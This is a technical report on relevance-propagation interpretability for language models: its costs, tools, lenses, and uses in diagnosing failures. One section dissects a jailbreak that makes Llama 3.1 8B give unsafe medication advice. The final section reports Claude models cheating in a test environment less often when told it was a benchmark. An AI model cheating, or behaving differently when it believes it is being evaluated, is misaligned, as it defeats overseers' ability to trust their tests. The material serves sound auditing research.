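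They also estimated the cost in dollars, assuming 130 watts per GPU and $0.16 per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, running all four GPUs costs about eight cents an hour. This covers only electricity, a small part of what an auditor would pay for such a machine.

### Long contexts and compressed weights

Attention matrices become the largest memory problem in long prompts, because their size grows with the square of the prompt length. Storing one matrix for each of the 32 heads in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 1 GB at 4,096 tokens and 69 GB at 32,768 tokens. Checkpointing does not help enough, since at the longer length the matrices for a single layer would fill most of a large GPU's memory.

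Fused attention kernels avoid storing these matrices. *LazyFlash* (2026) explains that the best-known one, FlashAttention, processes attention in small tiles and never writes the full matrix to the GPU's main memory. The amount of arithmetic still grows quadratically with sequence length.

Achtibat and colleagues did not use FlashAttention in their benchmark, because the methods they compared needed access to the attention weights. Their software library, LXT, has since removed this restriction for AttnLRP. The softmax rule needs no special code, so the program only has to halve the gradients of the queries and keys before they enter the kernel, and of the output after it leaves:

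```
def attention_attnlrp_fused(Q, K, V):
    return half(fused_attention(half(Q), half(K), V))
```

CP-LRP should work with such kernels too, because detaching the queries and keys before they enter the kernel makes the attention weights constant in the backward pass.

*LazyFlash* speeds up training by skipping blocks of the attention matrix that contribute little to the gradient, which makes the backward pass of attention up to 5.7 times faster. In LRP, the same shortcut would discard small amounts of relevance. This might be harmless for a heatmap, but these amounts can add up in a long document.

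Storing the weights with fewer bits also saves memory. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* says Mixtral 8x7b needs about 30 GB of GPU memory with 4-bit weights. At 16 bits, its roughly 47 billion parameters would take more than 90 GB. LXT still accumulates the relevance in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide range, to prevent numerical errors. That format keeps only two or three significant digits, so the *Quickstart* converts the scores to 32 bits before summing the entries of each token's vector.

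An attribution computed on a compressed model explains that model and may not apply to the uncompressed one. Achtibat and colleagues used 4-bit weights for Mixtral and left the effect of quantisation on the scores to future work. If the deployed model uses 16-bit weights, an auditor would need to check that the compressed and deployed versions behave alike on the prompts being audited and produce similar heatmaps for at least a few of them.

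### Why a graph costs more than a heatmap

A heatmap needs one backward pass, but the Dallas graph, with 257 neurons, took around 258. To automate the interpretation of such graphs, *ADAG* also computes how much of each neuron's activation came from each input token and how much the neuron contributed to each of the five highest logits. Computing the input-token contributions takes roughly one more pass per neuron.

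All these backward passes can share one forward pass, so a program can batch them. A single backward pass on a short prompt leaves much of a GPU idle while it loads weights. By sending many starting points back through the same stored computation together, the program can load each weight once for the whole batch. Batching uses more memory and doesn't reduce the arithmetic, but the GPU spends less time waiting.

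*ADAG* rewrote the code from the same team's earlier neuron study along these lines. It batched the gradient computations, removed unnecessary synchronisation between CPU and GPU, processed several prompts at once and split large models across GPUs. With four 80 GB H100 GPUs, it traced circuits for all 10,000 addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in about six hours. That is about 24 GPU-hours, or less than nine GPU-seconds per prompt.

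These prompts only ask for the sum of two numbers. A long document would take much more computing time, because every pass takes longer and more neurons at more positions can exceed the threshold. The new code also made it possible to trace circuits in Qwen3 32B. Computing time is therefore no longer a serious obstacle for a small set of short prompts at that model size, and most of the remaining work is interpreting and testing the graphs.

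### Rules written by hand

LXT inserts the stop-gradient rules described earlier into a model's code. To support another architecture, a developer has to find every step that needs a rule. The changes are short, but they modify model code from Hugging Face's library, and LXT's documentation warns that Hugging Face's regular updates break such edits.

LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* lists Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers as supported in version 2.1. It lists Qwen 3 as experimental because the attribution is "skewed toward first token". *ADAG* had a similar problem with Llama 3.1 8B, where the start-of-text marker received most of the attribution for neurons in later layers. *ADAG* excluded the marker from its profiles, which makes them easier to read but hides a large share of the scores.

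GPT-2 also needs special treatment because most of its logits are negative, which can reverse the signs in the heatmap, especially for short prompts. Adding a constant to every logit would leave the model's probabilities unchanged but could reverse the signs again. LXT's developers recommend starting the backward pass with 1 for the chosen token and $-1/N$ for each of the others, where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. These values sum to nearly zero, so a constant added to every logit has little effect. The developers say this works quite well but had not benchmarked it.

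LXT's list of supported models includes no mixture-of-experts models, although the documentation says the list is incomplete. LXT's rules for Mixtral belong to an older, slower version that its developers no longer maintain. An auditor of a current mixture-of-experts model would probably have to write and test new rules. A commercial auditor should also check the licence, since LXT's developers state that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

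### Rules for basic operations

DynamicLRP, a program by Lee and Millan Arias, avoids most of this manual work. It has rules for 47 basic operations, such as additions and matrix products, and applies them to the graph that PyTorch records for computing gradients. A new architecture that uses only these operations needs no new code. The program covers almost every operation in 15 architectures. Of the 25 operations it could not handle, 24 were in a Mamba model and one was in a speech model.

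The recorded graph does not contain everything that LRP needs. For an addition $c = a + b$, the derivative with respect to each input is 1 whatever their values, so PyTorch does not store $a$ and $b$. But a rule that divides the relevance of $c$ between them needs both. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward until it finds operations whose outputs PyTorch did store. It then recomputes $a$ and $b$ from those outputs and sends the delayed relevance down the paths it has already explored.

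Residual connections complicate this, because a placeholder may need a value from a part of the graph that the program cannot enter until the placeholder is resolved. DynamicLRP breaks the deadlock by letting placeholders search ahead. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the total work grows no faster than that of an ordinary backward pass. The memory overhead grows with the number of placeholders, which was 243 for the 1,465 operations in RoBERTa-large.

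The stop-gradient versions of LRP don't have this problem. They propagate gradients backward and multiply them by activations only at the end, so an addition passes the same gradient to both inputs.

Lee and Millan Arias measured speed and memory on a vision transformer:

| | iterations per second | peak memory | area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 59.9 | 2.1 GB | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 6.0 | 0.96 GB | 1.46 |
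| DynamicLRP | 9.7 | 1.6 GB | 1.46 |

DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's score and was faster, but used more memory. Both were much slower than gradient × input, even though all three need only one backward pass. The γ-rule is probably the main reason, because it requires extra computation in every layer that uses it. The stop-gradient rules for language models do not add this computation. On an older image network, DynamicLRP was slower than Zennit, a widely used LRP library, and again used more memory.

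There is also a reason to doubt some of DynamicLRP's scores. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance by absolute size:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|} \, R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|} \, R_c$$

Bach and colleagues warned about this kind of division because it makes evidence against an output look like evidence for it. In a transformer, it would affect every residual connection where a block's output opposes what is already in the stream.

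The coverage figure therefore shows only that a rule exists for each operation. The largest language model in that test was Llama 3.2 1B, and Lee and Millan Arias claim practical efficiency only for models of about 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Another program, autolrp, also works on an unmodified model, and its examples include GPT-2 and BERT.

### The routing problem

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the experts for each token, selects a few and combines their outputs:

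$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} p_i(x) \, E_i(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is the set of selected experts, $p_i$ is the weight the router gives to expert $i$, and $E_i$ is that expert's output. Computing time depends mainly on the experts that run, but the machine usually has to hold all of them in memory. A model with 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary 13B model but far more memory.

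LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between the two factors of each product $p_i E_i$, as it does for attention and gates. The extended CP-LRP freezes the weights $p_i$ and gives all the relevance to the experts. AttnLRP divides the relevance between the expert and its weight, then passes the weight's share through the router's softmax, which gave much better token scores on Mixtral.

Neither treatment covers the router's selection of experts. Suppose a router picks one of two experts, with scores of 1.01 and 1.00, and their outputs would be 5 and −3. Removing a word that contributes 0.02 to the first score would change the output from 5 to −3. LRP cannot detect this, because the second expert did not run and the selection has no useful gradient. An auditor can detect such cases by removing the word and checking which experts the router selects.

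The selection causes a different problem for integrated gradients. As the method moves from the baseline to the actual input, the router can switch experts, and each switch makes the output jump without contributing to the gradient. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the effect in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters of which about 1 billion are active. For 60 questions, the table gives the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the logit, as a percentage of that change:

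| Steps along the path | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Router selects again at every step | 121% | 47% |
| Selection fixed at the actual input | 37% | 17% |

Fixing the selection reduced the gap for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200. Short trials with Mixtral and a Qwen model showed the same general pattern. LRP works only at the actual input, so its selection is always fixed and these jumps do not affect its total. This makes LRP more convenient than integrated gradients in such models, but the convenience comes from leaving out the same effect.

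A smaller gap did not make the token rankings much better. Nguyen found that the gap's correlation with test results was only −0.26 for removal and −0.22 for insertion. Even with the incomplete totals, the rankings beat random ones for 91% of the predicted tokens in the test that removed prompt tokens.

### Anthropic's Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested LRP rules in the largest model to date. The paper introduced a different kind of tool, Anthropic's Jacobian lens (J-lens), which translates an internal activation into words the model is inclined to output, immediately or later in the text.

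An older method, the logit lens, compares an intermediate activation directly with the output vectors of the vocabulary. This assumes that all layers represent information in the same way. The J-lens first estimates how a change at one layer affects the end of the model. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, it computes the average matrix of derivatives

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

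over many prompts, positions $t$ and later or equal positions $t'$. To read an activation, it replaces all the remaining layers with this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ contains the output vectors. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Averaging matters because the derivative for a single prompt would also reflect how the model uses the information in that particular context.

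Anthropic's researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts to fit the lens. Fitting takes a lot of compute because backpropagation gives only one row of each matrix at a time. A model whose residual stream has 5,120 entries requires 5,120 backward passes per prompt, although each pass covers all the layers. Applying the fitted lens takes only one extra matrix multiplication per activation.

In roughly the first third of the model, the lists are noisy and hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers see this as part of a wider pattern in which coherent content appears only after an initial group of layers.

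### The R-lens

The R-lens, released in 2026, tests another explanation, which is that the early layers contain readable information but ordinary gradients lose it as they pass back through many layers. It is fitted like the J-lens, except that the backward pass uses three LRP rules: it freezes the normalisation factors, applies the identity rule to activation functions and applies the half rule to gated MLPs.

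The developers left the gradients through attention unchanged, including those through the normalisation of queries and keys. They neither froze the attention weights, as CP-LRP does, nor applied AttnLRP's half rule to the attention products. The experiment therefore tests the rules for normalisation and MLPs but provides no evidence on how relevance should pass through the softmax.

The release, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, covers five dense models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and three mixture-of-experts models. The developers used different rules for the latter:

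| | parameters (active) | experts and router | gradient of the shared expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B (3B) | MLP rules for all experts, router frozen | × 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B (10B) | no special rules | unchanged |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B (13B) | MLP rules for all experts, router frozen | × 4 |

The shared expert is a subnetwork that processes every token. Multiplying its gradient by 4 has no basis in LRP and breaks conservation. The developers tried several variants and kept the ones that gave the best readings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also replaces the single residual vector with several that it mixes together, and the developers froze the mixing coefficients.

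Their main test used prompts that should lead the model to represent a particular unstated word internally. In "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", that word is "Mars". Other prompts used foreign-language questions, misspelled words, rhymes and short passages that suggest a concept without naming it. At a chosen token in each prompt, the developers checked whether the expected word was in the lens's top ten, then averaged the results over layers and types of prompt.

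The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better in all the others, both in the first half of the layers and overall. The advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Individual examples show how much earlier a word can appear:

| Token in the prompt | Expected word | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
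| "sushi" | "Japan" | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| "Jordan" (the athlete) | "basketball" | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| "aganst" | "against" | layer 4 | never |

The R-lens also produced far fewer meaningless tokens in early layers. As a rough check, the developers trained linear classifiers to tell ten related concepts apart, such as ten athletes, and recorded the first layer where a classifier was almost perfect. The R-lens usually found the concept closer to that layer than the J-lens did. For landmarks, the R-lens found the concept before that layer, so the classifiers do not set a strict limit on how early a lens can find a concept.

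### Did the words matter to the answer?

A word that a lens can read from a model's activations may have no effect on what the model does. To test this, the developers used 30 two-step questions. For each lens, they took the direction it associated with the intermediate word and removed it from the activations at the prompt's second-to-last token. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the change, and a language model judged whether the answers were correct.

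Removing the R-lens directions from all layers lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens directions. The same was true of removing them from only the first half of the layers, except in the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. The difference was especially clear in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These results are better evidence than the word lists because they come from interventions on the original model.

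The test is still small. The eight answers to each question are not independent results, and all the questions were of one type. A larger drop in accuracy also does not prove that a direction represents only the intermediate word, because the direction might overlap with other information the model needs, including the answer itself. Removing the direction for an unrelated word with the same lens would help to separate these possibilities.

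The trend with size is less certain than it looks because the models come from different families, and the variants used for two of the three mixture-of-experts models, including the largest, were chosen as the best performers in a search. If that search used the same kind of prompts as the main test, it would have favoured the R-lens. The released lenses also average over only 25 prompts, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. Ordinary gradients may need more prompts to average out their noise, so a larger sample could remove part of the J-lens's disadvantage.

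Even so, the results weaken the idea that early layers contain nothing the model could express in words. They also suggest that freezing normalisation and correcting the MLP gradients still help in a model with 284 billion parameters. They do not show that token heatmaps or neuron circuits are faithful at that size, because the R-lens averages derivatives over many prompts and does not distribute the score of a particular answer.

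### Closed models

LRP requires access to a model's weights and activations, so an outside auditor cannot run it through an interface that returns only text. On a closed model, the developer has to run the method or give the auditor deeper access.

Anthropic's published work on its own models uses methods close to LRP, but not the full set of LRP rules. Its attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku use CP-LRP's rules for attention and normalisation, but not LRP's rules for MLPs. Its researchers applied the J-lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ordinary gradients, and freezing the attention patterns did not change their qualitative results. These studies show that a developer can run computations closely related to LRP on a closed commercial model, but they do not test whether LRP's relevance scores are faithful on such models.

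## Explaining failures and jailbreaks, and repairing models

A developer or auditor with access to a model's weights can try to use relevance scores to find out why the model gave a wrong answer, why a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training) works, or which neurons to change to stop an unwanted behaviour. In some of this work the scores are the whole explanation, while in other work researchers use them only to choose candidate changes, which they then test by intervening on the model.

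### Why the wrong token won

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* turns the question of why a model failed into a question about two tokens. If $t$ is the wrong token that the model produced and $c$ is a token that would have led to a correct answer, the method uses AttnLRP to distribute

$$\Delta \ell = \text{logit}_t - \text{logit}_c$$

over the prompt and the text generated so far. Positive relevance favours the wrong token and negative relevance favours the right one.

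The researchers collected failures of small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks, but could use only a minority of them:

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Usable | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | Qwen3 0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | long tasks with software tools | Qwen3 4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | mathematics | Qwen3 0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
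| EvalPlus | writing code | Qwen3 0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

For each failure, four language models proposed the earliest token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would lead the model to a correct answer. They found none for about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2, and they could not locate the wrong token in 43% of the failures on EvalPlus. They also dropped cases where the logits of the wrong token and its replacement differed by less than 1.

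This filter keeps failures that depend on a single token and removes those where the model lacks the necessary ability or where small errors build up over many steps. Auditors would often care most about the failures it removes. A looser filter might work, since in a trial with 12 cases, using other replacement tokens left an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens unchanged. The number of usable cases is unclear, because the percentages imply about 145 for IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus together, but an appendix gives 57 as the complete set.

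The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning on every benchmark except GAIA2. When they switched it on for 21 IFEval cases, 16 kept the same labels. In four others, the reasoning led to a different wrong token, and in the remaining case the model never stopped generating.

### How often the heatmaps helped

Two of the researchers inspected the heatmap for each case and decided whether it revealed the reason for the failure. If it did not, they examined a graph with one node for each token at each layer, which is much coarser than the neuron graphs described earlier. The heatmap alone explained most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but many failures on MATH remained unexplained even with the graph. In the first round of inspection, the researchers classified the type of failure only when they had explained the case. They did so for 18 of 21 cases on IFEval, 12 of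 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH.

In one unexplained case, Qwen3 0.6B wrote that $(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$ and then continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. The mistake came from how the model computed the power, not from any word in the prompt, so an explanation would probably have to trace individual neurons.

The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to words that should have mattered. In one IFEval case, the prompt prohibited commas, but Qwen3 0.6B used one anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it did not have negative relevance in this model, while it clearly did in Qwen3 4B.

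Such diagnoses depend heavily on the person making them. Before discussing their definitions, the two researchers agreed 71% of the time on IFEval, 50% on MATH and 47% on EvalPlus about whether a case was explained. They agreed on the type of failure between 39% and 58% of the time. After the discussion, agreement was measured only on EvalPlus, where it rose to 88% on whether a case was explained and 83% on the type of failure. The researchers also knew which instruction the model had broken, so they could easily have read a low score on that instruction as the cause.

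The study does include an intervention, the perturbation test on 60 cases mentioned earlier. The researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction:

| | Tokens masked on average | Cases where the wrong token lost its lead |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

So the error usually depended on the tokens that LRP ranked highest. The simpler gradient method found such tokens nearly as often, though it had to mask about twice as many. The test doesn't show that the model then answered correctly, because the new top token could be wrong too. It also doesn't check the most common diagnosis, that a word had too little influence, because masking tests the words that supported the error. The researchers could have tested that diagnosis by strengthening the neglected instruction,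 for example by repeating it, and checking whether the model then followed it. They also didn't compare LRP with leave-one-out, which would need only about 55 forward passes for an average IFEval case.

The explanations drawn from the graphs have less support. In one case the model should have begun its answer with a double angle bracket but wrote "First". The heatmap showed strong evidence for both. In the graph, the evidence for the bracket grew sharply at layer 16 and briefly exceeded the evidence for "First", but fell below it again in later layers. This is a plausible account, but the researchers did not change those layers to test it. From 23 such graphs, they suggest that repairs should target the last six to eight layers, where the largest shifts in relevance occur, but this is also only a hypothesis.

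### Do larger models improve for the right reasons?

The researchers tested the 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 models on the IFEval cases that Qwen3 0.6B had failed. The larger models scored the right token higher than the wrong one in most cases, and the relevance of the instruction changed from roughly neutral or positive to clearly negative. A similar change appeared during the training of Olmo 3 7B Think, mainly between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of its first fine-tuning stage. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* takes these changes as evidence that models improve by attending more to the task, not by exploiting superficial cues.

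Part of this result follows from the method. AttnLRP distributes the difference between the two logits as relevance, and that difference is negative whenever a model prefers the right token. The total relevance should therefore tend to become negative when a model corrects the error, whatever the reason, although the link isn't exact because AttnLRP's totals are only approximate. The division of relevance among the instruction, the rest of the question and the answer so far is more informative, but the study did not test it by intervention. The choice of cases also favours the later models, because every case was a failure of the smallest model or the earliest checkpoint.

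### Describing a circuit automatically

Inspecting graphs by hand is slow, and people can disagree about what they show. *ADAG* automates the work. It traces a circuit of neurons, builds a profile of each neuron, groups neurons with similar profiles and describes each group in words. The tracing step uses RelP, as did the team's earlier neuron graphs.

The profile consists of the two lists of scores mentioned earlier, one for the input tokens and one for the highest logits. For a neuron with activation $m$ on a given prompt, they are

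$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad c_j = m \, \frac{\partial \, \text{logit}_j}{\partial m}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of input token $i$. Researchers more often describe a neuron by the texts that activate it most and the words it directly promotes. That can miss long-range effects. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

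To group neurons, the program compares their input lists and their output lists separately, using cosine similarity. If $a$ and $c$ are now these two similarities, with negative values set to zero, it combines them as

$$S = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

and averages the result over all prompts where both neurons are in the circuit. This harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Suppose that two neurons respond to nearly the same words, with an input similarity of 0.9, but one promotes the answers that the other suppresses, with an output similarity of −0.8. An ordinary average would be 0.05, while $S$ is 0. If the output similarity were 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.5 and $S$ only 0.18. Neurons with opposite effects therefore rarely end up in the same group, where changing them together would partly cancel out. A standard clustering algorithm then forms the groups, though a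 person still chooses how many there should be.

To describe a group, one language model proposes a description and another predicts the group's scores from that description alone. The program keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real scores. On eight groups people had formed by hand for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of the inputs did about as well as an expert's, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. The automatic descriptions of the outputs did better than the expert's, at 0.81 against 0.65, although the program could choose the best of 20 attempts.

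The researchers tested the groups by silencing them, which means setting all their neurons to zero. For the Dallas question, silencing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, while silencing most other groups had little effect. They repeated this analysis on Qwen3 32B, where silencing a group labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 2.6%, while silencing most other groups left it above 99%. On the addition problem 18 + 24, however, neither silencing nor doubling any single group changed the model's top answer, so a group with a fitting description may still not be needed to produce the answer.

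### A jailbreak for harmful medical advice

The same team applied the program to a jailbreak of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that another project had found automatically. The user says they are in a hurry and asks for help with medication, and the model sometimes recommends taking pills without first checking what they are. The earlier project had also written roughly 150 variants with similar meanings, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 88.5%. *ADAG* traced a circuit for each variant and sorted the neurons into 20 groups.

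The researchers used relevance to identify the groups, then tested each one by intervention. They ran the original prompt with a group's activations either set to zero or doubled at every token, and generated 50 answers for each setting. A language model judged whether the answers were harmful and whether they were coherent. The table shows six of the 20 groups, two described by the words they respond to and four by their automatic labels.

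| Group | Neurons | Silenced: harmful | Silenced: incoherent | Doubled: harmful | Doubled: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 28% | 5% | 28% | 5% |
| Responds to "pills" | 13 | 88% | 21% | 20% | 7% |
| Responds to a dismissive word from the user | 23 | 12% | 7% | 90% | 13% |
| "Urgent medication reminders" | 51 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 9% |
| "Medication safety deflection" | 23 | 0% | 0% | 38% | 16% |
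| "Safety refusal trigger" | 22 | 28% | 12% | 66% | 24% |
| "Advice safety refusal" | 17 | 46% | 21% | 42% | 10% |

The first two groups had large effects. Silencing 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, so these neurons seem to normally help steer the model toward safe answers. About a fifth of the answers also became incoherent, which suggests that silencing them disrupted more than safety. Doubling the activations of the group that responds to the dismissive word raised the rate of harmful answers to 90%, with less incoherence.

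Silencing the group labelled "urgent medication reminders" reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0%, but this may not have repaired the model. The group acts mainly at the last position before the reply, and the researchers suspect that it supports following instructions in general. Without it, the model may give no harmful advice because it no longer responds to the request, and its answers can still be coherent.

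The labels are sometimes misleading. Silencing a group called "medication safety deflection" also reduced harmful answers to 0%, although it should have made the model less safe. Doubling the "safety refusal trigger" group raised harmful answers to 66%, when it should have produced more refusals. Correlations were also an unreliable guide to what a group does. Across the prompt variants, the relevance of the "advice safety refusal" group correlated most strongly with the jailbreak's success, at 0.74, but silencing and doubling this group had almost the same effect.

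Doubling raised the rate of harmful answers for 17 of the 20 groups, and the median rate after doubling was 42%. Disturbing almost any group therefore seems to make this jailbreak more successful. Results of 88% and 90% are well above that median, but 45% is not. Randomly chosen sets of neurons of the same size would have been a better control than the other groups. With 50 answers, the standard error is around 6 percentage points, so chance could explain a difference of up to about 18 points between two settings. The incoherence rates include odd-numbered percentages, which 50 answers cannot produce, so they apparently come from a different number of answers.

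The absolute rates also depend on the judge. The earlier project measured a success rate of 5.5% for the original prompt, compared with 28% here, with a different judge and different instructions. The researchers changed neurons only on this one prompt, so changing the 13 neurons may not protect the model against other requests. The Qwen3 32B replication covered only the state capitals and so provides no evidence on this question.

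Rewording the prompt is a simpler way to find out which words matter, and it requires no access to the model's internals. In the earlier project, rewording had already moved the success rate across almost the whole range. The neuron analysis adds candidate mechanisms for the effect of those words, but *ADAG* does not test whether a simpler ranking, such as ordinary gradients, would have found the same groups.

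### Removing the neurons behind a behaviour

Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use relevance to decide which parts of a model to delete. They average each component's relevance over a set of ordinary texts and over a set of prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour, and subtract:

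$$R^{\text{diff}} = R^{\text{general}} - R^{\text{unwanted}}$$

They then remove the components with the lowest differences. A neuron with a relevance of 0.2 on ordinary text and 3 on toxic responses has a difference of −2.8, so they remove it early. They keep a neuron with relevances of 5 and 3, because the model also relies on it for ordinary text. The method can also remove individual weights. The relevance of the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ is the amount of relevance that passes along that connection under the basic proportional rule, $a_i w_{ij} R_j / z_j$.

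They tested the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a language model from 2022. For toxicity, they used 93 prompts whose responses an automatic rating service had scored at 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. For repetition, they used 53 prompts that reliably made the model repeat itself. The ordinary texts were 128 samples from a large collection of web pages.

Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the first layer of each MLP, lowered the average toxicity of the responses. Removing about 7,000 weights, or 0.03% of those in the same layers, reduced repetition. Both effects varied in size from prompt to prompt, and Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues chart them without stating an average reduction.

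Deletion is an intervention, so the experiment gives causal evidence about the neurons selected by relevance. However, the researchers measured the results for individual prompts on the same prompts they had used to choose the neurons. They had picked those prompts for their extreme scores, which almost any change to the model could reduce. The comparison with other rankings is therefore more important than the reduction itself. The researchers also tried ordinary gradients and Wanda, a simpler method that multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations that reach it and needs no backward pass. Both gave partial improvements, but LRP was more effective at the same number of deletions.

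The model's general ability appeared unchanged in the best setting, while deleting more components damaged it considerably. The measure was perplexity on Wikipedia text, which shows how uncertain the model is about the next token. The same paper gives a reason not to rely on perplexity alone. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to make larger models smaller by removing half of their weights, this time those with the least relevance on ordinary text:

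| | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 3 8B: perplexity | Llama 3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5.48 | 59.7% | 6.13 | 63.9% |
| Smallest weights removed | 16.13 | 51.3% | 206.82 | 38.8% |
| Wanda | 6.94 | 55.9% | 9.86 | 57.1% |
| LRP | 7.14 | 54.7% | 9.82 | 55.2% |

Lower perplexity is better, and accuracy is the average over seven question-answering and reasoning tasks. On Llama 3 8B, LRP and Wanda had almost the same perplexity, but LRP's accuracy was nearly 2 points lower. A repaired model could likewise lose abilities without a visible change in perplexity, so an auditor would want to test it on a wider range of tasks, as well as on new prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour.

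At this sample size, Wanda, the simpler method, worked as well as LRP or better for making models smaller. LRP needed more data to give stable results. With 8,192 samples, it reached a perplexity of 11.35 on TinyLlama, a model of about 1 billion parameters, compared with 11.52 for Wanda with 128 samples. LRP was better at finding components for a specific behaviour. On the name task used to test RelP, it found smaller circuits in OPT than Wanda, gradients or activation size did.

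### Shifting relevance toward the image

Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe objects that are not there. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses AttnLRP to measure how much the model relies on the image, then increases that reliance as the model generates text. Its method, LIME, is unrelated to the older explanation method of the same name.

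Before each new token, LIME makes small changes to the keys and values in every layer so that more relevance falls on the image. It also penalises changes to the model's predicted probabilities, to keep the answer close to what the model would otherwise have produced. After several rounds, usually seven, the model produces the token and LIME discards the changes. The method also works for sound recordings.

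On a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a picture, LIME raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best existing method that doesn't use relevance reached 87.0%. When the same model described pictures freely, LIME reduced the share of sentences with an invented object from 52% to 42.7%. The share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%, so part of LIME's gain may come from the model saying less. A competing method mentioned 80.8% of the real objects, with invented objects in 46.6% of sentences.

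The study has good controls for the target of the intervention. The researchers kept the procedure the same and changed only which tokens gained or lost relevance:

| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| More on randomly chosen tokens | 83.4% |
| More on the image (LIME) | 90.4% |
| More on the object's region only | 92.1% |
| Less on the image | 82.7% |
| Less on the object's region only | 79.8% |

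Random changes made practically no difference, so the improvement does not come from simply disturbing the model. Reducing relevance on the object's region did more harm than reducing it on the whole image, as expected if the model uses that region to answer. According to the paper, though, this comparison used only questions about objects that were present, so the right answer was always "yes" and a general push toward "yes" would also have raised the score. Such a push cannot explain the results on the full benchmark, which also includes questions about absent objects.

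The intervention shows that changing the keys and values to shift relevance can change the answers, but not that the original relevance scores were accurate. All the controls use AttnLRP, so a simpler measure such as gradient × input might work as well. The repair also takes a lot of computation, because each round of adjustment differentiates through the relevance calculation itself, and every generated token requires several rounds.

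## What an auditor can conclude

An auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well only because something in the prompt suggested a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that placed two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line describing it as part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

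This comparison required no access to the models' internals. It answers the question directly, but only for one obvious line in one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The comparison doesn't show which signs matter when nobody has added one on purpose, or which parts of the model respond to them, and relevance scores could help with both.

### From one answer to new prompts

Suppose an open-weight coding agent has written a program that fails one of its tests. The user asks whether all the tests passed, and the agent honestly answers "No". The prompt contains a line about a benchmark and the name of a company that doesn't exist, and either could reveal to the agent that it is being evaluated.

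The auditor first has to choose what to explain. A contrast is again more useful than a single score, so the target is the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes". Suppose this difference is 3. If the agent reasons before it answers, its reasoning may have determined the answer much earlier, and the final token may only repeat it. The auditor would then have to explain an earlier token whose replacement leads to "Yes". Such tokens can be hard to find, as the study of benchmark failures showed.

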